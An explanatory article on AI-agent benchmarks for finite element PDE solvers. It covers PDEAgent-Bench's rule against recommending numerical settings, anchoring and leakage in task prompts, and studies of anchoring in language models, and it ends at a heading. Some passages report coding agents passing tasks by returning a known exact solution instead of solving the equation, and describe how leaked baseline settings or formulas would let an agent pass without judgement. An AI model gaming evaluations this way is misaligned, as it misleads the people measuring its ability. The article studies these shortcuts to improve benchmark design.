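# Anchoring and leakage in task specifications for AI agents: naming numerical decisions without recommending values

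## Which numerical decisions does a simulation task leave open, and what are anchoring and leakage?

A task specification is everything an AI agent receives about a job: the prompt text, any structured data, the interface rules and any accompanying guides. When the job is to write a physics simulation, the specification has to fix the physics, meaning the equation, the shape of the object, the material constants and the conditions at the object's edges. It can leave open the numerical decisions, which are the choices that the solver's author must make and that the physics does not settle. These include how finely to divide up space, how far to step forward in time and which algorithm to use on the resulting system of equations.

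Anyone who builds a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) therefore has to decide how much to say about these numerical decisions. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), in which agents write solvers for partial differential equations, names the role of each decision but recommends no values, to avoid anchoring and leakage. To judge this rule, a reader needs to know how the decisions affect a solver's error and running time, and what anchoring and leakage mean.

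### From an equation to a computed answer

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates an unknown quantity that varies over space, and often over time, to its rates of change. In the heat equation, for instance, a point warms or cools at a rate proportional to how sharply the temperature profile curves there. Most PDEs have no solution that can be written as a formula, so a computer approximates the solution by solving for finitely many numbers.

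The finite element method is one standard way to do this. *AutoPDE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a solver's developer first rewrites the equation in an integral form, then replaces the unknown function with polynomial pieces on a mesh. This turns the PDE into a large linear system, with one equation per unknown, which an algebraic solver then solves.

The mesh divides the object into small cells, often triangles, and the mesh size h is roughly the length of a cell's longest edge. Smaller cells approximate the solution more closely, but more of them are needed to cover the object. The element degree p is the degree of the polynomial used in each cell. Quadratics and cubics can fit a curved solution better than linear pieces (p = 1), but they need more unknowns per cell. If the problem changes over time, the time step Δt is the interval between one computed state and the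 next, so halving it doubles the number of states to compute.

The remaining decisions concern the linear system. The linear solver is the algorithm that solves it, either directly, by factorising the matrix, which takes steeply more computation as the matrix grows, or iteratively, by repeatedly improving a guess. A preconditioner is an easily computed approximate inverse of the matrix that helps an iterative solver finish in fewer iterations, though a better one usually takes more work to build and apply. The tolerance is the leftover error at which the iterations stop. A loose tolerance saves time, but if it is too loose, the leftover error outweighs any accuracy gained from a finer mesh. *Comparative study of finite element methods using the Time-Accuracy-Size (TAS) spectrum analysis* (Chang, Fabien and colleagues, 2018) lists solver tolerance as one possible cause when the error stops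 falling on finer meshes.

A few choices are plainly wrong for a given equation. Conjugate gradients, a common iterative solver, needs a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. The Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency, can produce a matrix with both positive and negative eigenvalues. Dong and colleagues point out that conjugate gradients can diverge in this case.

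### What accuracy costs

For smooth solutions, the error of the finite element method obeys a simple bound:

‖u − u_h‖ ≤ C·h^(p+1)

Here u is the exact solution, u_h is the computed one, and the double bars denote the L² norm, which measures the size of their difference over the whole domain. The constant C depends on the solution and on the shape of the cells, but not on h. Halving h therefore divides the bound by 2^(p+1), which is 4 for linear elements, 8 for quadratic and 16 for cubic. The number of unknowns grows as h^(−d) in d dimensions, so halving h in two dimensions roughly quadruples it.

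A worked example from the University of California, Irvine, *RATE OF CONVERGENCE OF QUADRATIC ELEMENT FOR POISSON EQUATION*, matches this almost exactly. The Poisson equation, −Δu = f, can describe the steady temperature u that a heat source f produces; Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u. With quadratic elements on a square, going from h = 1/16 to h = 1/32 cut the error from 5.70 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.13 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of 8.0, and raised the number of unknowns from 1,089 to 4,225. With a multigrid preconditioner, which corrects the solution on coarser meshes as well as the finest, the solver needed 11 iterations at both 4,225 and 66,049 unknowns. Each halving of h increased the solve time about 3.5-fold, slightly less than it increased the number of unknowns.

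To judge whether a finer mesh is worthwhile, Chang and colleagues suggest multiplying error by solve time, where lower is better. If solve time grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, the product scales as h^(p+1−d). With each refinement, it halves for quadratic elements in two dimensions and stays flat for linear elements in two dimensions. For linear elements in three dimensions it doubles, because four times the accuracy takes eight times the work. These rates assume a smooth solution. Near a corner that points into the domain, or a sudden change of material, the solution may have too few well-behaved derivatives for a higher degree to achieve its full exponent.

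Time-dependent problems can be much more expensive. An explicit method computes the next state directly from the current one, so each step is cheap, but a step that is too long makes the result blow up. *PDEs, Stability*, a set of notes from Brigham Young University, derives the limit for the one-dimensional heat equation on an evenly spaced grid:

αΔt/Δx² ≤ 1/2

where α is the diffusivity and Δx the spacing. The reason is easy to see in the worst case, a zigzag pattern that changes sign from each grid point to the next. Writing r for αΔt/Δx², *PDEs, Stability* gives a growth factor that reduces, for this pattern, to 1 − 4r per step. Once r exceeds 1/2 that factor drops below −1, and the zigzag grows without limit. With α = 1 and Δx = 0.1, the longest stable step is 0.005, so reaching time 1 takes 200 steps. With Δx = 0.05 it takes 800.

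Those notes cover finite differences, a simpler method related to finite elements. *Stability of explicit Runge-Kutta methods for high order finite element approximation* (Huang, Kamenski and Lang, 2015) proves a corresponding limit for finite elements of any degree. The limit depends on the ratio between diagonal entries of two matrices in the method, which shrinks as h² on a uniform mesh. Halving h in two dimensions therefore requires about four times as many unknowns and four times as many time steps, or roughly sixteen times the arithmetic. The gain may also be less than eightfold, because the simplest explicit scheme has a time error proportional to Δt, which drops only by a factor of four.

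An implicit scheme can avoid the stability limit, but it has to solve a linear system at every step. Whether it takes less compute than an explicit scheme depends on the case.

### Why several answers can be right

*Error control*, a tutorial by Dokken, Langtangen and Logg for the finite-element library DOLFINx, solves one Poisson problem with element degrees 1 to 4 on five meshes, from 4 by 4 to 64 by 64 squares, with each square split into triangles. Suppose a benchmark sets its accuracy threshold, the largest error that still passes, at 0.001. Twelve of the twenty combinations of degree and mesh would pass. The table gives the coarsest passing mesh for each degree. The number of unknowns is (pN + 1)², where p is the degree and N is the number of squares per side.

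| Element degree | Coarsest passing mesh | Error | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none; 64 by 64 comes closest | 0.00137 | 4,225 |
| 2 | 16 by 16 | 0.00055 | 1,089 |
| 3 | 8 by 8 | 0.00034 | 625 |
| 4 | 4 by 4 | 0.00072 | 289 |

By the error bound, linear elements on a 128 by 128 mesh should also meet the accuracy requirement, with an error of about 0.00034 and 16,641 unknowns. Comparing unknowns somewhat overstates the advantage of high-degree elements, since they produce denser matrices. Even so, very different solvers pass. Degree 4 on the 64 by 64 mesh uses 66,049 unknowns and gives an error of 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, over a million times smaller than the task requires. If the benchmark also sets a runtime threshold, that extra accuracy might make the solver too slow to pass.

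The passing settings lie in a region between too much error and too much runtime. This region shifts with the equation, the geometry and the threshold, so an agent that submits only once has to estimate where it is. Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026) note in *SimulCost*, a benchmark on choosing simulation parameters, that human experts develop an intuition for this through experience and then adjust their guesses by trial. A benchmark can test this judgement by leaving the decision open.

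The decisions also depend on one another, so a number taken from one solver may be useless in another. A 4 by 4 mesh passes comfortably with degree 4 but gives an error of 0.243 with degree 1. Refining the mesh does not always make up for a poor method. Dong and colleagues simulated a slotted disk carried once around a circle, which should end exactly as it started. With a basic first-order scheme, going from 96 to 256 cells per side took about 18 times as long and lowered the relative error only from 1.19 to 0.95. A fifth-order scheme reached 0.46 with 96 cells per side. An agent given a suitable mesh would still have done badly if it had chosen the first-order scheme.

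### How an evaluator gets a trusted answer

To compute a submission's error, the evaluator needs a trusted reference solution. Most PDEs have no closed-form solution, so a common method is to work backwards. The evaluator chooses a formula for the solution, applies the equation's operations to it, and uses the result as the source term. *MOOSEnger* (2026) writes this as s* = L(φ*), where φ* is the chosen solution and L stands for those operations. Evaluating the same formula on the boundary gives the boundary data, and evaluating it at time zero gives the initial condition for a time-dependent problem.

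Dokken and colleagues built their Poisson problem this way:

choose u = cos(2πx)·cos(2πy); then f = −Δu = 8π²·cos(2πx)·cos(2πy).

The solver receives f and the values of u on the boundary, and must recover u inside. Such a u is called a manufactured solution. It need not describe anything physical, because its purpose is to make the error exactly measurable. In *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Salari and Knupp presented this method for checking simulation codes and said it can expose any coding mistake that changes the order of accuracy (the exponent in the error bound). *MOOSEnger* uses ten such problems to test whether an AI agent sets up correct simulations in the MOOSE software.

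A benchmark that uses this method needs to hide the formula for u from the agent, which could otherwise skip the simulation, evaluate the formula at the requested points and return an answer with essentially no error in almost no time. Where no formula exists, the evaluator can compute the reference numerically on a very fine mesh, and the settings of that run are also worth hiding.

### Anchoring and leakage

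Anchoring is a shift in an agent's answer toward a number it has seen, beyond what the information in that number justifies. Suppose a specification includes a sample output file with the line "mesh_resolution: 128", typed only to show where an integer goes. If an agent would have chosen 40 cells per side without the sample and chooses 110 with it, the whole shift is anchoring, because the 128 carried no information about the problem. If the specification instead reports that a 128 by 128 mesh gave an acceptable error on this problem, some shift toward 128 is justified, and only the excess is anchoring. That excess is hard to isolate in practice, so experiments are cleaner when they use placeholders or other uninformative numbers. Cao and colleagues use the verb "anchor" more loosely, for models that stick to the range of parameter values in the worked examples they received.

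Leakage occurs when the specification contains information that the evaluator meant to keep hidden, such as the formula behind a manufactured solution or the mesh that produced the reference. This counts as leakage whether or not it affects the agent's choices. If a file path in the task data ends in "reference_P3_N96", the settings have leaked, even if the agent ignores the path or would have picked cubic elements and 96 cells anyway.

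The placeholder 128 can anchor an agent without leaking anything, provided it has no connection to the hidden settings. The file path can leak information even if it doesn't bias the agent. An agent can also use a leak without being anchored. Copying the reference run's mesh is a sensible response to strong evidence, although the score then no longer measures the agent's own judgement. Both problems can occur together, as when a specification recommends a 64 by 64 mesh, 64 is the hidden reference setting, and the agent keeps it after switching to linear elements that need a finer mesh. An evaluator can find the leak by comparing the specification with the hidden records, but has to run the task with and without the number to establish anchoring.

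### Three levels of disclosure

For any single decision, a specification can stay silent, describe the decision's role, or recommend a value. For the time step in a heat problem, the three might look like this:

| Level of disclosure | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Silence | The equation, the final time and the output format, with no mention of a time step |
| Role-only description | "Choose a time-step size. It affects stability, accuracy and runtime." |
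| Recommended value | "Use a time step of 0.001." |

The level can differ between decisions, so a specification might describe the role of the mesh and omit the tolerance. Physical data such as the diffusivity and the final time fall outside this scale because they define the problem, and no agent can solve it without them. A range such as "between 32 and 128 cells" counts here as a recommended value because the agent could adopt either endpoint.

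A specification that doesn't mention a decision can still contain numbers that resemble a value for it. If the evaluator needs the answer at 50 by 50 output points, the specification has to say so, and that 50 looks like a mesh resolution even though the solver may use any mesh internally. Role-only text can also give information away. If a list of decisions includes "stabilisation", the agent can infer that the plain method may oscillate on this problem. A textbook rule such as αΔt/Δx² ≤ 1/2 falls between the second and third levels, because it gives no time step by itself but determines the largest time step that will work once the agent has chosen a spacing.

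## How does PDEAgent-Bench name decisions while hiding values?

*PDEAgent-Bench* contains 645 cases from 11 families of equations, including the Poisson, heat, Helmholtz and wave equations, linear elasticity and several models of fluid flow. In each case, a language model or coding agent has to write a complete finite element solver, and may choose any mesh, element degree, time-stepping scheme and linear solver. The evaluator runs the solver, times it and compares its output with a reference solution on a fixed grid of points. All 645 cases exist for the Python library DOLFINx, 510 for Firedrake, also a Python library, and 313 for the C++ library deal.II.

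PDEAgent-Bench gives its rule about numerical decisions in an appendix on how to build new cases. In the fifth of eight steps, a case's author may list the decisions the agent will have to make, such as mesh resolution, element degree, time-step size, linear solver and preconditioner, and stabilisation (extra terms that suppress false oscillations). The entries "describe the role of each decision" and leave out recommended values and the hidden calibration settings. The paper explains the rule only briefly, as "avoiding prompt anchoring and leakage from the reference pipeline". It cites no study of anchoring and gives no example of it.

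Listing the decisions is optional, and the main case-record fields the paper prints include no place for such a list. The four worked examples don't have one either. The next construction step is automatic validation, which looks for problems such as duplicate identifiers, missing fields and unreadable formulas. None of the checks the paper describes would catch a case author who wrote "mesh resolution: try 64". Evidence of how the benchmark names decisions in practice has to come from the rest of the prompt.

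### What the agent reads

A script builds every prompt from the case record in a fixed order. The prompt opens with a short summary in plain English, such as a request to solve a steady Poisson problem on a unit square in DOLFINx. It then gives the general form of the equation and the case specification, a structured record of the coefficients, source term, domain, boundary and initial conditions, and output grid. After that, it describes the function or program the agent must write, the files it must produce and the sandbox rules. It ends with a guide to the library's current syntax. Based on the paper's usage totals, the prompts for GPT-5.4 averaged about 5,200 tokens (word fragments).

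PDEAgent-Bench does most of this naming next to the general equation, where each family has one line on what to watch for. The Helmholtz line includes "mesh resolution relative to wavelength matters". This role-only description is especially useful because the agent can calculate the wavelength, 2π/k, from the wavenumber k in the case specification. For k = 15, the wavelength is about 0.42, so the agent can work out that the cells need to be a good deal smaller than that, but it still has to decide how much smaller.

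The prompts give less help for other families. An agent learns from the heat equation's line that the problem needs time integration, but not what the size of the time step affects. The Poisson line covers coefficients and boundary conditions and doesn't mention the mesh. The line for Stokes flow (slow, viscous flow, in which the solver computes velocity and pressure together) mentions the choice of elements for the two quantities but doesn't name a pair that works. The prompts therefore omit some decisions and describe only the role of others, in proportions that vary by family.

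The output format also names some decisions. A solver can save optional diagnostics with its solution, in fields for mesh resolution, element degree, number of time steps, solver type, preconditioner type and tolerance. The printed format shows only a data type for each field, such as "integer", so an agent can see which settings exist but has no values to copy.

The library guides are a more likely source of unintended numerical hints. It's hard to explain how to create a mesh without showing the function call, and the call needs a number of cells. According to the paper, the guides contain no reference solutions, calibration settings, thresholds or solver recipes tailored to individual cases. A guide could meet that description and still anchor an agent with a generic example that uses 32 cells per side.

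The paper's main text also lists "optional numerical hints" among the contents of the plain-English description but doesn't define them. This may refer to the one-line considerations, and the sample summary in the appendix contains no hints. But the phrase could also cover a statement like "about 64 cells per side usually suffices", which would break the rule even if 64 had nothing to do with the hidden settings.

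### What the evaluator keeps

The evaluator's copy of each record has a second block of data, which the script leaves out of the prompt. The table compares the prompt with the evaluator's copy.

| Matter | What the agent receives | What the evaluator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | The source term and the boundary and initial data that follow from it | The formula, or the numerical reference solution |
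| Mesh, element degree, solver tolerances | A free choice | The settings of the calibration and reference runs |
| Accuracy requirement | Notice that a hidden limit exists | The baseline's error and the threshold |
| Runtime requirement | Notice that a hidden limit exists | The baseline's runtime and the threshold |

The first row leaks more than it appears to, because the boundary data in all four worked examples repeat the hidden formula. The other rows seem sound, at least in the prompt.

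They offer less protection outside the prompt. The public release includes the thresholds and the scripts that generate the reference solutions and calibration runs, so that other researchers can audit the scores and add cases. An agent that works only from the prompt can't use this material, but a model whose training data included the repository might, and *PDEAgent-Bench* reports no test for that. The execution sandbox has no internet access, but the model writes its code outside the sandbox.

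### Why the calibration settings are close to a passing recipe

For each case the evaluator has two solutions with different jobs. In 536 cases the reference solution, used for scoring, comes from a manufactured solution, which the evaluator samples directly at the output points. In the other 109 it comes from a numerical run with a finer mesh, stricter tolerances and, where appropriate, a higher element degree. The calibration baseline is a separate solve, and it only sets the thresholds:

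e(u) = ‖u − u_ref‖ / ‖u_ref‖

accuracy threshold = max(10 · e_base, 10⁻⁶)

runtime threshold = 3 · t_base

Here e(u) is the relative error of a solution u, u_ref is the reference solution, and e_base and t_base are the baseline's error and runtime. A submission has to run, return output in the right format and stay within both thresholds.

An agent that copied the baseline's mesh, element degree and solver would get roughly the baseline's error and runtime, which are about a tenth of the permitted error (less where the floor of 10⁻⁶ applies) and a third of the permitted time. The copy wouldn't have to be exact. Suppose the baseline used quadratic elements on a two-dimensional mesh with 64 cells per side. The error grows as the cube of the cell size, so the agent could make the cells 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.15 times larger before it failed on accuracy. If solve time is proportional to the number of unknowns,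 it could make them √3 ≈ 1.73 times smaller before it failed on time. Anything from about 30 to 110 cells per side would pass, so an agent that had seen the 64 could choose a passing mesh without using any judgement.

The settings of a numerical reference run would be less useful to an agent trying to cheat. In two dimensions, a reference mesh with cells half as wide as the baseline's has four times as many unknowns. A solver with those settings would be very accurate but would probably exceed the time limit, which is three times the baseline's runtime.

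The floor of 10⁻⁶ exists because some baselines are almost exact. The smallest baseline error is 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, and a threshold of ten times that would be unreasonably strict for other solvers. The floor applies in 155 cases, 24% of the total. The median accuracy threshold across all cases is 0.0023, or 0.23%. A few thresholds are very loose. The highest is 0.49, for a case in which the baseline and the finer reference still differ by 4.9%. PDEAgent-Bench discarded cases where that gap reached 5%.

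Two of the paper's worked examples show how the thresholds work. In both, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a DOLFINx solver for the Helmholtz equation.

| | Disc, k = 8 | Square with a hole, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | 1.16 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.60 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Accuracy threshold (floor) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Model's elements and largest cell size | Quadratic, 0.008 | Quadratic, 0.015 |
| Model's error | 6.50 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁶ |
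| Model's runtime and limit | 2.16 s of 21.1 s | 1.30 s of 28.1 s |
| Result | Pass | Fail on accuracy |

In the second case the method was fine and the solver had used less than a twentieth of its allotted time. By the cubic rule, cells about 8% smaller would have passed. A leaked cell size of 0.01 would have passed comfortably, with an error near 4 × 10⁻⁷. A reasonable-sounding recommendation such as "ten cells per wavelength" could have made the result worse. It gives cells of 0.042 here and, if the cubic rule holds on such a coarse mesh, an error about 28 times the limit.

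The accuracy multiplier of 10 and the runtime multiplier of 3 are judgement calls, but they don't seem to affect the ranking much. PDEAgent-Bench rescored the three best models on DOLFINx with accuracy multipliers from 2 to 100, and their order stayed the same. Moving the runtime multiplier between 1 and 5 changed each model's pass rate by at most 4 percentage points, so few of these solvers ran close to the time limit. However, an elasticity solver among the worked examples failed on time alone, taking 7.53 seconds against a limit of 4.80.

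### What a failed attempt reveals

The main test is single-shot. In a second test, an agent whose solver fails gets a report and can try again, up to three attempts in total. The report includes the whole original prompt, the first 2,000 characters of the agent's code and a description of the first check the solver failed.

The middle part depends on the failure:

- After a crash or a badly formatted output, the agent sees the error message and a checklist of common mistakes.
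- After an accuracy failure, it may see its own relative error. It also gets general suggestions, such as checking the boundary conditions, the mesh resolution and the time stepping.
- After a runtime failure, it may see its own runtime, with suggestions such as a more efficient solver, less mesh refinement or looser tolerances.

The agent never sees the thresholds, the baseline or the reference solution, but it can still infer something about them. If an error of 1.30 × 10⁻⁶ fails, the threshold must be lower, and if a solver fails for being too slow, it had already met the accuracy threshold.

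The direction of the failure is more useful than these bounds. On the square with a hole, an agent with feedback wouldn't know how far it had missed by, but halving the cell size should cut the error about eightfold, to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which passes. Even if the direct solver then took eight times as long, it would finish in about 10 seconds of the permitted 28.1. After a near miss like this one, an agent with feedback can make up for the missing value with one more attempt, but a single-shot agent fails the case.

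### How the models scored

On DOLFINx, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best single-shot pass rate, 54.1%, ahead of Opus 4.7 (47.8%) and GPT-5.4 (46.0%). Qwen3.6-Plus reached 23.4% and DeepSeek V3.2 4.2%. Three agent frameworks built on GPT-5.4 scored lower than the bare model. CodePDE passed 44.7%, OpenHands 43.6% and Mini-SWE 3.7%. The other two libraries were harder, with best scores of 45.9% on Firedrake and 32.3% on deal.II.

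For most models, the most common failure was a program that crashed or returned invalid output, which a better mesh size wouldn't have fixed. Numerical decisions matter more for the stronger models, whose programs usually run. On Firedrake, 40.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's submissions ran but were too inaccurate, and on deal.II, 35.1% were accurate but too slow. Some of the inaccurate submissions probably had mistakes in the equations or boundary conditions, which no recommended value would fix.

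Naming a decision also doesn't guarantee that a model will make it well. The prompt's line on Stokes flow is one of the more specific ones, but GPT-5.4 was the only system to pass more than a quarter of the Stokes cases on DOLFINx, with a pass rate of 34.4%.

Two further tests changed the help that a model received. GPT-5.4 took the three-attempt test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got a code template that included the imports, input handling, time loop and file output. Gemini had to fill in the mesh, elements, integral form and solver settings, and the template contained no recommended values.

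| Model and setting | DOLFINx | Firedrake | deal.II |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, single-shot | 46.0% | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.4, three attempts with feedback | 59.8% | 43.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single-shot | 54.1% | 32.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with code template | 56.3% | 35.3% | 35.8% |

Feedback helped agents pass about 89 more cases on DOLFINx. *PDEAgent-Bench* attributes this gain mainly to repairs of implementation errors, such as crashes, wrong output formats and misused library functions. It doesn't report how many of the extra passes came from changing the mesh or time step, so the gain doesn't show how well agents correct their numerical decisions.

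With the template, about 14 more cases passed on DOLFINx, which is a small effect, and each case was run only once. Results got worse for some equation families, and the paper suggests that a fixed structure can interfere with otherwise workable solutions. This resembles anchoring, except that the influence comes from a code layout rather than a number.

Neither test varies the numerical advice. PDEAgent-Bench ran no prompts that recommended a mesh size or time step, good or bad, and none that left out the one-line considerations. The scores show that the better models can often choose workable settings themselves, but not whether a recommended value would have anchored those models or how much it would have raised the pass rate, if at all. The rule may well be right, but the paper supports it only with the half-sentence of rationale.

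### Later results and a conflict over the prompts

Dong and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the benchmark, have since tested their own agent, AutoPDE, on a 191-case version with eight equation families. AutoPDE diagnoses the equation and chooses a method in writing before it writes any code, then tunes the settings through trial runs. It passed 54.5% of cases with either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT 5.1. The best competing system, OpenHands with GPT 5.1, passed 40.3%. The cases and models differ from those in the original paper, so the near match with Gemini's 54.1% is a coincidence.

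Dong and colleagues' description of the prompts is harder to reconcile with the rule. They say the prompt for each case includes the pass criteria and, for manufactured cases, the exact solution in symbolic form, both of which *PDEAgent-Bench* explicitly rules out. AutoPDE's tuning fits Dong and colleagues' newer account, since the agent compares its measured error and runtime with the case's targets and then adjusts the mesh, element degree or tolerances. In one printed trace, the agent even labels the problem as a manufactured solution in its notes. The prompts may have changed between versions, or one of the papers may describe them wrongly.

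The scores suggest that the models made little use of any formula they were given. Evaluating it should have been enough to pass, yet in single-shot use, Claude Opus 4.6 passed none of the 40 heat cases, and none of its 40 programs ran to completion. Still, if the models did have the formula, these runs didn't meet the rule's aim of preventing leakage, even though the prompts avoided mesh sizes. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a survey that lists PDEAgent-Bench among the tests of solver code, recommends that comparisons report the information available to each agent as well as its success rate. Reporting that information here would settle whether the two sets of scores measure the same task.

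AutoPDE can also look up advice on methods that the benchmark does not give. Its text guide for each equation family covers typical elements, stabilisation, solvers and common mistakes. For Stokes flow, a typical choice is quadratic elements for velocity and linear ones for pressure, the sort of detail that the benchmark's one-line description leaves out. On 107 cases from four difficult families, removing the guides and the written choice of method cut the pass rate from 48.6% to 14.0%.

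This large drop doesn't isolate the effect of recommended settings, because the experiment removed two things at once. The share of programs that ran to completion fell from 57.9% to 21.5%, almost as far as the share that passed. The guides seem to have helped the agent produce working code at least as much as pick good numbers. On 50 easier Poisson cases, AutoPDE with Claude Opus 4.6 passed 84%, while the same model passed all 50 from a single prompt with no guide.

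*Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (Linghu and Wang, 2026) offers a more direct comparison on a different benchmark. Linghu and Wang built 290 tasks, and in their main test about one pass in ten came from a program that returned the exact solution without solving the equation. In a follow-up, they told the agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, not to do this and gave it 128 new tasks under three guides. The first guide fixed the difference formula, the time-stepping method, the boundary treatment and an internal grid four times finer than the output grid, with code examples. The second fixed the same choices in prose only. The third left them to the agent.

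The agent passed 80, 80 and 77 of the 128 tasks. A gap of three tasks is too small to show that the prescribed settings helped, and it doesn't suggest that an agent of this quality needs them. In the main test, however, which used the older GPT-5.2, tasks that prescribed more of the discretisation had higher pass rates, with a regression coefficient of 0.141 on the fraction of runs that passed by solving the equation. The older model may have had more to gain from prescribed settings.

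The follow-up still comes closest to the missing experiment because it compares fixed numerical choices with open ones on the same tasks, but it addresses only half of the rationale. Linghu and Wang prescribed sensible settings, chosen to work across their tasks, so following those settings closely was unlikely to hurt an agent's results. A test of anchoring would need irrelevant or wrong numbers.

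## Do numbers in a prompt shift a language model's answers?

Psychologists have tested people with irrelevant numbers since the 1970s, and researchers have more recently adapted their experiments to language models.

### Anchoring in people, and an index to measure it

In the best-known experiment, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of each participant. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, even though the spin was plainly not evidence about the United Nations.

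The effect also occurs in technical work. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation* (2005), Aranda and Easterbrook asked people how long a software project would take. Some participants read a guess of 2 months and others a guess of 20 months, both from someone who admitted having no relevant experience. The second group gave much longer estimates. Designers can fixate on whole solutions as well as numbers. In *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith asked participants to design a spill-proof coffee cup and showed some of them an example with a straw and a mouthpiece. Those participants tended to reproduce these features, even though the instructions ruled them out.

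Psychologists often measure the strength of the effect with an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if both groups give the same median answer and 1 if their medians are as far apart as the anchors, as they would be if everyone copied the number. The wheel experiment gives (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual human range at about 0.4 to 0.6.

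The index is convenient for testing a task specification because it needs only two versions of the text, each with a different number. The evaluator doesn't have to know what the agent would have chosen without any number.

### General-knowledge questions

Huang and colleagues wrote 100 questions with the help of a language model and put them to 11 models. Sixty questions used semantic priming, in which the anchor appears in an earlier question about the same quantity. For example, the experimenters might first ask whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. The other 40 used numerical priming, in which the anchor is unrelated to the question. The experimenters might mention that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then ask how much a pelican weighs.

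They asked each question about 100 times per condition for most models. A semantic question counted as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4. A numerical question counted if the unrelated sentence changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Anchoring index, semantic | Semantic questions anchored | Numerical questions anchored |
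|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Larger models were better at ignoring the numbers, especially unrelated ones, but even the best of them shifted substantially on about a third of the semantic questions.

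The numerical measure ignores direction, so if the slot machine shows 114, a pelican estimate that drops from 5 kg to 3 kg counts just as much as one that rises from 5 kg to 7 kg. It therefore shows how much an unrelated sentence changed the answer, but not whether the answer moved toward the number. The semantic measure may count a reasonable inference as anchoring. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords might have picked 2,500 because it is plausible, which would give a respondent some reason to move toward it.

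A smaller experiment on prices, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025), also found large differences between models. It queried five models 20 times under each of two anchor conditions. GPT-4o had an index of 13.12%, or about 0.13, and GPT-4.5 had 5.67%. The other three gave identical answers on every run, whatever the anchor. Because the experiment used only one pricing scenario, it's hard to tell whether those three models resist anchors or just have a fixed answer to that scenario.

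### What the number changes inside a model

A sampled answer can hide part of the effect, because a number in the prompt may make some answers more probable without changing the one sampled. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) therefore computed the probability of every whole-number answer from 0% to 100% to questions like the one about the United Nations. He tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, with several pairs of anchors, each pair 55 points apart. The probability-weighted average answer was usually higher with the high anchor than with the low one, but the size of the difference varied greatly between models.

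Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much the anchor itself contributed. The prompt had four parts: an opening scene, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. The anchor's contribution to a given answer was its Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory:

β = (1/8) · Σ [v(S with the anchor) − v(S without the anchor)]

Here v is the logarithm of the answer's probability, and the sum runs over the eight ways, S, of keeping or deleting the other three parts. The anchor's contribution didn't always change in the same direction as the average answer. A shift in the output is therefore not proof that the anchor's own contribution grew, since the number can also affect the answer in combination with the rest of the text. The models tested are much weaker than the ones that write PDE solvers, so the method is more useful here than its ranking of them.

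Huang and colleagues studied ten questions on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had shown anchoring. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which ones affect the answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the layers before the middle of the network. They influenced the answer no more than the words naming the subject of the question did. The researchers concluded that the effect is shallow and that later processing might be able to dilute it.

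Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a cleaner comparison. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options and put a sentence about a slot machine, which included a number, before each one. In the control version, a string of Xs of the same token length replaced the number. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of each, which was further trained to follow requests.

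On average, the answers of all four models shifted toward the anchor. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers moved down by 0.141 of the range of options after a low anchor and up by 0.202 after a high one. In one example the options run from 15 to 49 days, so an upward shift of 0.202 would be about 7 days. Adding the two shifts gives a figure close to an anchoring index, which is about 0.34 for this model and about 0.09 for the instruction-tuned Llama model.

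Owusu and colleagues then traced the circuit behind the effect, the set of connections between model components that produces it. They scored each connection by how much it changed the balance between the correct option and the anchor. Among the top 5% of connections, about two-thirds were the same for low and high anchors, and a circuit found with one anchor worked almost as well for the other. A model therefore seems to process low and high anchors through largely the same connections.

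The circuits were less stable across training. On low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92% of the effect in that model, but the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29% of it. So even if one release of a model isn't affected by stray numbers, the next one might be.

The layers where anchoring occurs also depend on the model family. Owusu and colleagues found the Llama circuits mostly in earlier layers, in line with Huang and colleagues' result for the same model, but the Qwen circuits in the middle and later layers. Anchoring in early layers may therefore be specific to Llama.

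### How far reasoning helps

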